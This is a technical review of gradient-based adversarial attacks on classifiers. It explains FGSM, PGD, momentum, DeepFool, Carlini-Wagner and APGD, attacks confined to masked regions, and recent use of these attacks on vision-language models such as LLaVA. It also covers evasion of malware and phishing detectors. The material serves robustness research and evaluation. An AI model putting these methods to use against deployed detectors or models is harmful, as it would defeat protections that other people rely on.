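# Gradient-Based Adversarial Examples and Perturbations Confined to Part of the Input

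## Adversarial examples, gradients and protected regions

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. Most research concerns classifiers, which take a list of numbers called features (such as the pixel values of an image or the keyword counts of a file) and return one label from a fixed set. The field's best-known picture, reproduced in the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019), shows a photograph of a panda that a network labels correctly, next to a copy with faint added noise that the same network labels "gibbon" with high confidence. The noise came from the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel up or down by the same small amount, according to the model's derivatives.

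Wiyatno and colleagues also require that the altered input still look like a valid one to a human. This requirement suits photographs but is less suited to malicious files, which have to get past a detector and which a person may never look at. The wider definition, any deliberate alteration that causes an error, covers both.

### Origins

Adversarial examples are older than deep learning. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace them to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a spammer could defeat a linear spam filter by changing a few words, starting with those that had the largest weights in the filter. For some years researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to fool. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive attack on a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files worked on only 0.025% of the files,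 and they credited the nonlinearity. Biggio and Roli say this was a mistake, because the attack was suited to linear models and its failure was little evidence of how a better attack would do.

The better one used the gradient, which gives the direction in which a function changes fastest at a given point. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013, reposted 2017), Biggio, Corona, Šrndić, Laskov and colleagues followed the gradient step by step to attack support vector machines and small neural networks. The linear PDF detectors they tested almost always failed once the attacker had added five to ten keywords to a file.

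Szegedy and his co-authors reached the same technique in the same year, but for a different reason. According to Biggio and Roli, they wanted to see what deep networks had learned, so they searched for the smallest change that would alter a label, expecting it to show up in the object or its background, but it was nearly invisible. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" for the altered images. On handwritten digits, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, perturbations averaging about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard for a person to read but left accuracy at 51%, so the direction of a change matters far more than its size.

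Those networks were tiny by later standards, but the problem persists. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists adversarial examples as an unsolved challenge in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and notes that stronger attacks have repeatedly broken published defences. It names adversarial training among the more promising defences. In this method, developers generate adversarial examples during training and train the model on them with the correct labels.

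### The size of a perturbation

The perturbation, δ, is the difference between the altered input and the original input, x, so the altered input is x + δ. To judge whether a perturbation is small, researchers mostly use four measures of size, known as ℓp norms (ℓ0 is not strictly a norm but is usually called one). The last column gives the size, under each norm, of a perturbation that changes two of six features, δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0, 0, 0).

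| Measure | What it counts | Size of this δ |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | number of features changed | 2 |
| ℓ1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.7 |
| ℓ2 | Euclidean length | 0.5 |
| ℓ∞ | largest single change | 0.4 |

The budget, ε, is the largest perturbation size the attacker may use, and it must be stated with the norm that measures it. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, a common setting for images, lets the attacker change every pixel by up to eight of the 255 steps in an 8-bit scale. An ℓ0 budget of 8 lets the attacker change up to eight features by any amount within their valid range. Biggio and Roli report that ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks change all pixels slightly and produce something like a blur, while ℓ1 attacks change a few pixels a lot and leave a salt-and-pepper pattern.

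Outside images, the right norm depends on how hard each change is for the attacker to make. In the PDF experiments, each feature was a keyword count and the attacker could only add keywords, so the ℓ1 size of a change was the number of keywords added.

### The input gradient and the Jacobian

Training a network relies on a loss L, a number that grows as the output departs from the correct label y. The developer computes the derivative of L with respect to each weight and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker can use the same machinery with the weights held fixed, differentiating with respect to the input features instead. The resulting list of derivatives is the input gradient, ∇ₓL. For a small enough perturbation,

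L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + ∇ₓL · δ

where the dot stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. A feature with a large positive derivative is worth increasing, a feature with a large negative one is worth decreasing, and a feature with a derivative near zero is barely worth touching.

The gradient of a linear score w · x + b with respect to x is the weight vector w at every point. In a deep network, the gradient changes with the input, so the linear approximation holds only near the current input. Most attacks therefore take many small steps and recompute the gradient at each one.

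The gradient can also be useless. Biggio and colleagues found that their neural-network detectors seemed much more robust than their support vector machines because the networks' score was almost flat over large regions, so the attack stalled after a few steps. When they added a term that pulled the altered file towards known legitimate files, the attack had a slope to follow again and many more evasions succeeded. Later papers use the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradients that are useless to an attacker although the model has not become robust. This is easy to mistake for robustness. Wiyatno and colleagues recount that several defences accepted at a leading 2018 conference depended on this effect, and that attackers circumvented them shortly after the acceptance decisions.

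The Jacobian has a separate derivative for each class and input feature, whereas the loss gradient combines the classes into one number per feature. The Jacobian's entries are ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ, where Fⱼ is the model's output for class j and xᵢ is feature i. For a digit image with 784 pixels and ten classes, it has 7,840 entries, against 784 in the loss gradient. By the chain rule, the loss gradient is a weighted sum of the Jacobian's ten rows, so the Jacobian also shows which class outputs rise and which fall as a given pixel increases. Papernot and colleagues call it the forward derivative in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015). They used it to compute an adversarial saliency map, which scores each feature by how much changing it would help the attack.

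All this takes computation, which researchers count in passes. A forward pass evaluates the model once, and a backward pass computes derivatives back through it once. Computing the input gradient takes one of each. Since a backward pass differentiates a single number, a full Jacobian for ten classes ordinarily takes ten backward passes. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of gradient-based attacks, limits and counts passes rather than iterations, because one attack may use two passes per iteration while another restarts several times or tunes its settings inside each iteration.

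### Access, goals and transfer

Computing a gradient directly requires access to the model itself. NIST calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture, training data and hyperparameters, and black-box when the attacker has little or no knowledge and can at most send inputs and read the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between. White-box access is a very strong assumption, as NIST concedes, and is mainly used to test a system against the worst case. Real attackers often don't use gradients. NIST cites a study of a commercial phishing detector that found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages the detector had marked uncertain. The attackers had made them by cropping, masking and blurring, without any optimisation.

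A black-box attacker who sees confidence scores can estimate the gradient by trying nearby inputs. One who sees only the final label can search along the boundary where the label flips. An attacker can also build the adversarial example on a substitute model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it fools the real model too.

The transfer of adversarial examples between models surprised its discoverers, though early results were uneven. Szegedy and colleagues generated adversarial digits for each of six small models and tested them on the other five, producing error rates from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair. Biggio and colleagues had more consistent results with PDF detectors. Attacks using a substitute model trained on 100 files, a fifth of the number used to train the real detector, worked almost as well as attacks with full knowledge of the detector. However, the attacker knew the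 features and the type of classifier, and could use the real detector to label the substitute's training files.

Attackers also differ in what error they want. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, so it raises the loss for the true label y. A targeted attack wants one particular wrong label t, so it lowers the loss for t. (Biggio and Roli call these error-generic and error-specific, and keep "targeted" for attacks on particular users or samples. The older security literature follows their usage.)

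### Fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks

An attacker wants a confident error and a small perturbation, but these goals conflict. Cinà and colleagues classify gradient-based attacks by which goal they hold fixed. A fixed-budget attack limits the perturbation's size to ε and seeks the greatest loss within that limit. A minimum-norm attack seeks the smallest perturbation δ that makes the model err, regardless of confidence. Biggio and colleagues posed the fixed-budget problem in 2013, and Szegedy and colleagues posed the minimum-norm problem.

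Biggio and Roli argue that the fame of Szegedy's version spread the misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. A defender can easily stop an input that has only just crossed the decision boundary by moving the threshold slightly. A security test should therefore assume that an attacker who can make a larger perturbation will do so to cause a confident error. This seems right for security, but minimum-norm attacks have a practical advantage in measurement. The attack success rate at budget ε is the share of tested inputs on which the attack reaches its goal with a perturbation no larger than ε. Once an evaluator knows the smallest successful perturbation for each input, they can find the success rate at every budget by counting. A fixed-budget attack usually needs a new run for each ε.

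### Protecting part of the input

So far the attacker could change any feature. Suppose now that some are off limits. Call them the protected region, and the rest the permitted region. A mask M, an array of the same shape as the input, holds 1 for each permitted feature and 0 for each protected one. Writing ⊙ for entry-by-entry multiplication, and taking features scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the constrained fixed-budget problem is

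maximise L(x + M⊙δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖M⊙δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x + M⊙δ ≤ 1.

Wherever M is 0, M⊙δ is also 0, so the original value is unchanged. The last condition keeps every feature in its valid range, so that a pixel, for example, can't be darker than black. The minimum-norm version keeps the mask and the valid range, and minimises ‖M⊙δ‖ₚ subject to the model making an error.

Biggio and Roli express the same restriction with bounds instead of a mask. They give every feature a lower and an upper bound, and set both to the original value for any pixel that must not change. Unlike a mask, bounds can also express partial protection. In the PDF experiments, the lower bound was the original keyword count, so counts could rise but not fall.

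Any perturbation the mask allows is also allowed without it, so the mask can't raise the maximum loss an attacker can achieve. It may lower that loss a lot or hardly at all, depending on which features it protects.

Parts of an input are often off limits because the attacker can't reach them. Someone who wants to fool a face-recognition camera can wear printed eyeglass frames but has no control over the wall in the background or the recorded pixels. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) simulated such frames in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, where they covered 6.5% of the image.

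In other cases the attacker can change a feature, but doing so would ruin the input. Malware that evades a detector is useless to its author if it no longer does its damage. Biggio and colleagues allowed only additions to their PDF files because removing an embedded object tends to corrupt the file, while objects can be added safely by creating a new version of the document. NIST reports that in network security, attacks designed for freely adjustable inputs such as images produce examples that violate the data's constraints and so can't exist as real traffic.

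The remaining reason is that somebody would notice the change. Wu and colleagues point out that most people would take a few stickers on a stop sign for vandalism, while a printed poster over the whole sign would look highly suspicious. This concern limits where the change is much more than how strong it is. In the abstract attack they propose, the attacker may fill a small rectangle with any pixel values. The rectangle is therefore a patch, which is a small connected permitted region whose contents are limited only by the valid pixel range.

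### A six-feature example

A model small enough to work through by hand makes the effect of a mask easy to see. Let the input have six features, each confined to the range from 0 to 1, and let the model compute the score

f(x) = w · x + 0.7, with w = (4, −3, 2, −1, 0.5, 0.5).

The model assigns the input to its correct class while the score is positive. Every feature starts at 0.5 and the weights add up to 3, so the starting score is 0.5 × 3 + 0.7 = 2.2. The attacker must bring it down to zero.

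The model is linear, so the gradient of f is w at every point and the first-order approximation is exact. Raising the first feature by 0.1 raises the score by 0.4, while the same change to the fifth raises it by 0.05. The attacker can change each feature by at most 0.5 in either direction. With a mask M, the attacker needs a δ within those limits for which w · (M⊙δ) = −2.2.

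## How gradient methods choose a direction over the whole input

If no feature is protected, the attacker in the six-feature example can change any of the six. The combination that succeeds with the smallest perturbation depends on the norm used to measure it.

### The best first-order step

Write g for the input gradient. Close to x, a perturbation δ raises the loss by about g · δ, so the attacker wants the δ that makes g · δ as large as possible while ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε. Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on sums of products, limits the gain:

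g · δ ≤ D ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ εD, where D = (|g₁|^q + |g₂|^q + …)^(1/q) and 1/p + 1/q = 1.

D is the dual norm of g, which means the size of the gradient measured with exponent q instead of p. The attacker reaches the limit with the step

δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ) · (|gᵢ| / D)^(q−1).

Summing δᵢgᵢ over i gives εD^q / D^(q−1) = εD. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) uses the same inequality to adapt its attack to different norms. Particular values of p give three quite different steps.

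| Norm of the budget | Best step | Greatest first-order gain |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ (q = 1) | move every feature by ε, up or down according to the sign of its derivative | ε × the sum of the absolute derivatives |
| ℓ2 (q = 2) | move along the gradient, scaled to length ε | ε × the Euclidean length of g |
| ℓ1 (q → ∞) | spend the whole budget on the feature with the largest absolute derivative | ε × that derivative |

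Under an ℓ0 constraint, which Hölder's inequality doesn't cover, an attacker who may change k features by up to r each should pick the k features with the largest absolute derivatives. The gain is r times the sum of those absolute derivatives. If the features have different limits, the attacker should rank them by absolute derivative times limit.

In the six-feature example, the absolute weights add up to 11. Moving every feature by ε against the sign of its weight lowers the score by 11ε, so an ℓ∞ budget of 2.2 / 11 = 0.2 suffices. The altered input is (0.3, 0.7, 0.3, 0.7, 0.3, 0.3), and its score is exactly zero. The Euclidean length of w is √30.5, or about 5.52, so the attacker needs an ℓ2 budget of 2.2 / 5.52, or about 0.398. That perturbation is roughly (−0.289, 0.216, −0.144, 0.072, −0.036, −0.036), which changes the heavily weighted features most.

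Each step is best only in its own norm. The sign step has an ℓ2 size of 0.49, well above the ℓ2 step's 0.398, and the ℓ2 step moves the first feature by 0.289, which exceeds an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2. The valid input range can also rule out a step. In ℓ1 the formula puts the whole change, 2.2 / 4 = 0.55, on the first feature, but that feature starts at 0.5 and can't go below zero. The attacker has to get the remaining 0.2 of the score change from the second feature, which raises the total ℓ1 size to 0.567.

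### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, applied the ℓ∞ step to whole networks:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It takes one forward and one backward pass, plus a clip that sets any out-of-range pixel to the nearest valid value. L is usually the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to the correct class. The classifier's last layer outputs a raw score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

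Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable to the sign step because designers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. In a linear model with n features and an average absolute weight of m, the step changes the score by εmn, so its effect grows with n while the ℓ∞ size of the perturbation stays at ε. With the same ε and m, the effect on a photograph with 150,000 values is almost 200 times the effect on a 784-pixel digit.

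The method was effective for how little computation it needs. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 gave a shallow softmax classifier an error rate of 99.9%. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A budget of 0.25 would be very large for a photograph, but MNIST pixels are close to pure black or white, and people can still read the digits. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, a convolutional network misclassified 87.15% of the altered pictures at ε = 0.1.

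Wiyatno and colleagues list a variant called fast gradient value, which uses the raw gradient instead of its sign. Dividing the gradient by its Euclidean length and multiplying by ε gives the ℓ2 step from the table.

### Where the linear picture fails

For logistic regression, whose score is linear, FGSM finds the worst possible perturbation within the budget ε. On a model that tells 3s from 7s, Goodfellow and colleagues used it to raise the error from 1.6% to 99%. FGSM has no such guarantee on a deep network, where its perturbation falls short of the worst one as soon as ε grows.

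In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) ran FGSM on the Inception v3 image classifier, using all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The smallest perturbation budgets (ε), starting at 2 of the 255 pixel steps, halved the accuracy. Raising ε to 32 reduced it almost no further. Accuracy approached zero only near ε = 128, where the noise makes the picture unrecognisable to people as well. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), by the same three researchers, reports an error rate of about 63% to 69% for every ε from 2 to 32. If the loss were linear, it would increase sixteen times as much at ε = 32 as at ε = 2.

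Researchers disagree about how linear neural networks are. Goodfellow and colleagues followed the logits of one digit along the FGSM direction and found them conspicuously piecewise linear, with the same wrong answer over a wide range of ε. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) measured the target class's logit on the straight line from an original image to an adversarial one and found a correlation above 0.9 with a linear trend. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) computed the exact linear pieces that such a line passes through. The path to an FGSM image crossed many pieces, and FGSM directions tended to cross more than random directions did. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation.

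Both sets of measurements can be right, because a line with many small bends can still climb steadily overall. But the bends matter to the attacker, because the gradient gives only the slope of the first piece. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) found successful perturbations whose dot product with the gradient was negative, so the linear approximation predicted a lower loss. They also found that successful perturbations matched the gradient less closely as they grew larger. At small ε, the loss was often linear enough for FGSM to come close to the results of attacks that needed much more computation.

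A single large step can overshoot, as a made-up example with one feature shows. Suppose the loss rises at a rate of 1 per unit for the first 0.05 of change in the feature, then falls at the same rate. A single step of 0.2 goes past the peak and leaves the loss 0.1 lower than at the start. Steps of 0.01, with the gradient recomputed at each step, reach the peak and stay near it, for a gain of about 0.05.

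### Iterating: the basic iterative method and PGD

Kurakin and colleagues turned this into the basic iterative method:

x₀ = x, and xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))).

Clip returns every pixel to within ε of its original value and to the valid range. One version of the method sets the step size α to one pixel intensity level and the number of iterations to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, or 20 at ε = 16. This is enough to reach the ε limit with few steps left over. Other versions set α to ε divided by the number of iterations, so the steps can't add up to more than ε.

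On the same ImageNet test, the iterative method caused more misclassifications than FGSM at every ε below 48, with finer perturbations that left the picture intact. A targeted version, which lowers the loss for the class the model considers least likely, did better still. Kurakin and colleagues chose this target because untargeted attacks on ImageNet often produce uninteresting errors, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. They report in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* that over 99% of the resulting images were misclassified. Iteration helps most when the attack aims for a specific class. Carlini and Wagner assigned random target classes to images for Inception v3 and searched for the smallest ε that worked. FGSM reached the target on 2% of the images at any ε, and the iterative method reached it on 99%.

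Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the general form of the same idea. After each step, the attacker replaces the result with the nearest point inside the budget. For ℓ∞, this projection is the clip that Kurakin and colleagues used. For ℓ2, it shrinks δ to length ε whenever δ is longer. Mądry and colleagues also started from a random point within the budget instead of from x. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) explains that this random start makes projection necessary, since an attack that starts away from x can leave the budget even when its steps add up to no more than ε.

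With random starts, an attacker can rerun the attack from a different point and may find a higher loss. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. It stopped at many different local maxima that were far apart but had very similar loss values, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only first-order information will find much higher maxima than PGD does, though they allowed that isolated higher maxima might exist that gradient methods would not find.

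The conjecture justified adversarial training with PGD, and the trained networks give a sense of how much extra steps and restarts strengthen the attack. These are the accuracies of the adversarially trained MNIST network at ε = 0.3.

| Attack | Gradient computations per image | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 91.8% |
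| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 2,000 | 89.3% |

An attack that uses two thousand times as much computation as FGSM lowers accuracy by 6.3 points more. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255, a similarly trained network had 56.1% accuracy against FGSM, 50.0% against seven-step PGD and 45.8% against twenty-step PGD.

The differences look modest because these networks had trained against PGD. Networks that trained on FGSM examples with a large ε learned to handle that narrow set of perturbations but had no robustness to PGD. A good score against FGSM alone is therefore weak evidence of robustness. Mądry and colleagues cite other researchers who reported 70% accuracy against FGSM at ε = 0.7, although an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image a uniform grey.

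### Momentum

Iteration has a cost when the attacker can't differentiate the real model and relies on transfer from a substitute. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, argue that an iterative attack follows the substitute's gradient so closely that it ends in a local maximum peculiar to that model. They compare this to overfitting. Their remedy is to step along a running total of past gradients:

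mₜ₊₁ = μmₜ + ∇ₓL(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓL(xₜ, y)‖₁, and xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(mₜ₊₁).

The decay factor μ sets how much weight earlier gradients get, and μ = 0 gives the ordinary iterative method. The method divides each new gradient by its ℓ1 norm because gradients vary a lot in scale between iterations, and one large gradient would otherwise outweigh the rest.

Dong and colleagues made adversarial images on Inception v3 and tested them on other ImageNet models. On Inception v3, FGSM succeeded on 72.3% of images, and the iterative method succeeded on 100% both with and without momentum. On the related Inception v4, FGSM succeeded on 28.2%, the plain iterative method on 22.8% and the momentum method on 48.8%. Against a model trained on adversarial examples from several networks, the rates were 4.8%, 4.1% and 7.8%. Momentum therefore about doubled the plain iterative method's success rate on both models,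 but the rate remained low against the defended one. The momentum method won both the untargeted and the targeted attack competitions at the 2017 NIPS conference.

### DeepFool

The methods so far all fix ε. DeepFool looks for the smallest perturbation instead, and for a linear two-class model it needs only one formula. The shortest way from x to the boundary, where the score f is zero, is straight along the weight vector:

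δ = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖₂².

With f(x) = 2.2 and ‖w‖₂² = 30.5, this is the ℓ2 solution to the six-feature example. For a network, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues replace w with the gradient at the current point, take the step, and repeat until the label changes. This process tends to settle on the boundary itself, so they multiply the final perturbation by 1.02 to cross it.

When there are several classes, the current class has a separate boundary with each rival class. DeepFool estimates the distance to each boundary by dividing the gap between the two class scores by the Euclidean length of the difference between their gradients, then steps towards the nearest one. For other norms, the dual norm replaces the Euclidean length. Each iteration therefore needs a gradient for every class it considers, rather than the gradient of a single loss.

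On the networks that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested, DeepFool's perturbations were between about 3.5 and 25 times smaller than those of FGSM, with FGSM's ε set to the smallest value that fooled 90% of inputs. Part of that gap arises because they measured ℓ2 size, while FGSM optimises ℓ∞. The attack of Szegedy and colleagues also minimises ℓ2, so it is a fairer comparison. DeepFool's perturbations were only slightly smaller than that attack's, but it was faster. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues don't claim that DeepFool finds the smallest possible perturbation, since each step is greedy.

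### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner found much smaller perturbations than DeepFool by optimising longer and choosing the loss more carefully. Their ℓ2 attack is targeted. For a target class t with logit zₜ, it minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · h(x + δ), where h = max(largest other logit − zₜ, −κ).

With κ at its usual value of 0, h is positive while another class scores higher than the target and zero once the target's score is at least as high as every other. While h is zero, the objective depends only on the size of δ, so the optimiser keeps shrinking the perturbation. An attacker who wants a confident error can use a larger κ, which pushes the target's score above the others by a margin.

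The constant c sets the trade-off between the two terms. If it is too small, the optimiser barely changes the original image. A large c makes the first steps move towards the target class in whatever direction lowers h fastest, which produces a needlessly large perturbation. Carlini and Wagner use binary search to find the smallest c for which the attack succeeds.

They also had to keep pixels between 0 and 1. Clipping after each step interferes with optimisers that remember earlier steps, because the clip moves the point without their taking account of it. Clipping inside the objective creates flat spots, since a pixel that has gone past its limit has a derivative of zero and can't find its way back. Their solution is a change of variables,

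x + δ = ½(tanh(v) + 1),

where the optimiser adjusts v freely. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, always lies between −1 and 1, so every v gives a valid image.

On CIFAR-10, the average ℓ2 perturbation was 0.17 for Carlini and Wagner's attack, using the easiest target class for each image, and 0.85 for DeepFool. For untargeted attacks on ImageNet, the averages were 0.32 and 0.91. Carlini and Wagner's ℓ∞ attack, which replaces the norm with a penalty on every change above a gradually falling threshold, had a smaller advantage. With random targets on CIFAR-10, its average ℓ∞ perturbation was 0.013, compared with 0.014 for the iterative sign method, and both had a 100% success rate.

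### Why the choice of loss matters

Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates for the second term. On MNIST with random targets, cross-entropy always succeeded, but its perturbations had an average ℓ2 size of 4.35, against 3.47 for the logit difference. Three losses built on softmax probabilities failed on about half the images. Cross-entropy did worse than the logit difference because its gradient is tiny near a confidently classified image and grows exponentially on the way to the boundary, so no single value of c suits both ends of the path.

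The same flatness had made defensive distillation look like a strong defence. This training method inflates a network's logits, and in Carlini and Wagner's replication their average total absolute size rose from 5.8 to 482. The softmax then gives the top class a probability so close to 1 that the gradient rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, a case of obfuscated gradients. Earlier attacks had succeeded 0.5% of the time against distilled networks, and the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded every time. The optimiser that Szegedy and colleagues had used also worked once Carlini and Wagner gave it the new loss, so the choice of optimiser was not decisive. FGSM, however, kept failing even after they scaled the logits back down, and they could not explain why.

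*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traces the problem to the scale of the logits. Let p be the probability of the correct class. In the gradient of the cross-entropy, the gradient of the correct class's logit is multiplied by 1 − p, and the gradient of each other logit by that class's probability. As p approaches 1, all these factors approach zero. Multiplying all logits by 100 changes none of the model's decisions, but it pushes p towards 1. The sign step ignores magnitude, so it still works when the gradient is tiny, but not when the gradient has rounded to zero.

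Let a be the logit of the correct class and b the highest logit of any other class. The logit difference, b − a, doesn't flatten out and turns positive exactly when the model errs, but it still depends on scale. Croce and Hein propose the difference-of-logits ratio, or DLR:

DLR = (b − a) / (largest logit − third-largest logit).

The ratio doesn't change because the numerator and denominator scale together. An invented three-class example shows the difference, with the correct class listed first.

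| Quantity | Logits 10, 7, 4 | Logits 1000, 700, 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − p (cross-entropy factor) | 0.05 | about 10⁻¹³⁰, which 32-bit arithmetic stores as zero |
| Logit difference | −3 | −300 |
| DLR | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The two models in the table make identical decisions, but the second would look perfectly robust under PGD on the cross-entropy. Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence whose gradient was zero in almost every coordinate. PGD had no effect on it at first, but when they divided the logits by a constant, accuracy under attack dropped sharply.

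### What APGD automates

Croce and Hein criticized PGD for two more reasons. Its step size is fixed, so the result depends heavily on a value the evaluator has to guess. The loss also usually levels off after a few iterations, so a run of 1,000 steps may be no stronger than a much shorter one. In their version, Auto-PGD (APGD), the evaluator chooses only the number of iterations.

APGD starts with a step size of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole permitted range, and adds a momentum term that gives the previous move a weight of a quarter. It can halve the step at set checkpoints, the first after 22% of the iterations and the second after 41%, with shrinking gaps after that. It does so if fewer than three quarters of the moves since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since that checkpoint and the step was not halved there. After halving the step, the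 search restarts from the best point found, because small steps are useful only near a good candidate. A longer run explores for longer before narrowing its search, and ends with a higher loss.

To test this, Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness. APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models with the cross-entropy loss, 37 with the logit difference and 35 with DLR. Most of the models on which it did worse had obfuscated gradients, and a very large fixed step worked best on them. The table gives the models' average accuracy under attack, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

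| Loss | Best single version of PGD | APGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Logit difference | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Replacing the cross-entropy loss gains the attacker more than four points, while the better step rule gains 0.8 to 1.9. DLR and the logit difference perform similarly on average, but DLR is safer because on individual models the logit difference did up to 21% worse than DLR and never more than 5% better.

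These results limit what we can conclude from the conjecture of Mądry and colleagues that no first-order attack finds much higher peaks of the cross-entropy than a well-run PGD. Even if the conjecture is true, the model doesn't always err where the cross-entropy peaks, and a fixed step size doesn't guarantee that PGD runs well.

### The same attacks on current vision-language models

Researchers still use these algorithms, with little change, on models that take an image and text together. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) uses PGD to alter the images given to LLaVA and Llama 3.2 Vision, leaves the questions unchanged, and measures how much worse the models answer questions from VQA v2, a standard collection. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) applies the iterative sign method to four small open models, including Qwen2.5-VL-3B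 and Phi-3.5-Vision, using a single graphics processor. Because these models write descriptions rather than choose a label, a judge decides whether a targeted attack has made the description fit the target image instead. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) covers white-box untargeted attacks on LLaVA with adversarially trained image encoders, for both captioning and question answering.

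Restarts seem to matter much more in *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) than they did on MNIST. The paper tests its own defended model against one, two, four and eight independent runs of PGD. On OxfordPets, a set of pet photographs, accuracy fell from 85.2% with one run to 54.9% with eight. On DTD, a set of textures, it fell from 57.6% to 37.8%. Twenty starts lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network by less than three points. One likely reason for the larger drop is that the 2026 defence combines several randomly altered views of the image, so any single run follows a noisy gradient. Accuracy fell with every doubling of the number of runs, so there is no reason to assume that eight runs give the lowest accuracy the attack can reach.

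The researchers also tried a standard attack on randomized defences, which averages the gradient over several random draws at each step. With four draws, the model kept 73.14% accuracy on Caltech101, a set of object photographs, and 28.72% on DTD, which is 27 and 16 points above a rival defence. The researchers conclude that obfuscated gradients don't explain their gains. Four draws is a small number for that conclusion, since they say more draws give a more precise estimate of the gradient.

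Using many attacks doesn't help if they all take gradients from the wrong model. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) tests a defence that corrects images before they reach CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. The evaluation uses PGD with 10 and 100 steps at budgets from 1/255 to 16/255, a ten-step Carlini-Wagner attack, and AutoAttack, an ensemble that Croce and Hein built around APGD. Every attack uses the gradients of CLIP without the defence, so the tests measure how well the defence repairs images made by attackers who don't know about it. An attacker who does know can include the correction step in the gradient.

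## How saliency-guided methods choose a few features

FGSM, PGD and DeepFool change nearly every feature of an input. When each changed feature makes an attack harder, an attacker would rather change a few features by a lot, which means keeping the ℓ0 size of the perturbation small. Choosing those features is hard because there are too many sets to try. A 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit, for example, has about 10⁵⁷ possible sets of 32 pixels.

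A greedy attack picks features one at a time and never revisits a choice. In the six-feature example, it produces the same perturbation as the ℓ1 attacker. Moving the first feature to its limit takes 2.0 off the starting score of 2.2, and moving the second takes off the remaining 0.2. No single feature can take off more than 2.0, so the perturbation's ℓ0 size of 2 is the minimum.

Greedy selection is optimal here because the model is linear, so changing one feature doesn't alter the effect of changing another. In a deep network, these effects depend on each other, so changing a feature that looked useful at the start may turn out to help little.

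### Explaining a prediction and changing it

A saliency map scores each input feature by its influence on a model's output. Wiyatno and Xu (2018), in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, note that researchers first devised these maps to visualise how classifiers reach their predictions. The map can be displayed as an image that highlights the pixels that most affect the predicted class's score.

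An adversarial saliency map scores features by how useful they are to an attacker, so it can rank them very differently from an explanatory map. Suppose a network labels a digit "1" and the attacker wants it labeled "7". A pixel that raises the scores of both classes equally has a lot of influence on the prediction, so an explanatory map would show it brightly. But it doesn't help the attacker, because it brings "7" no closer to overtaking "1". Another pixel might help if it were lighter, but it is already white and can't be lightened further.

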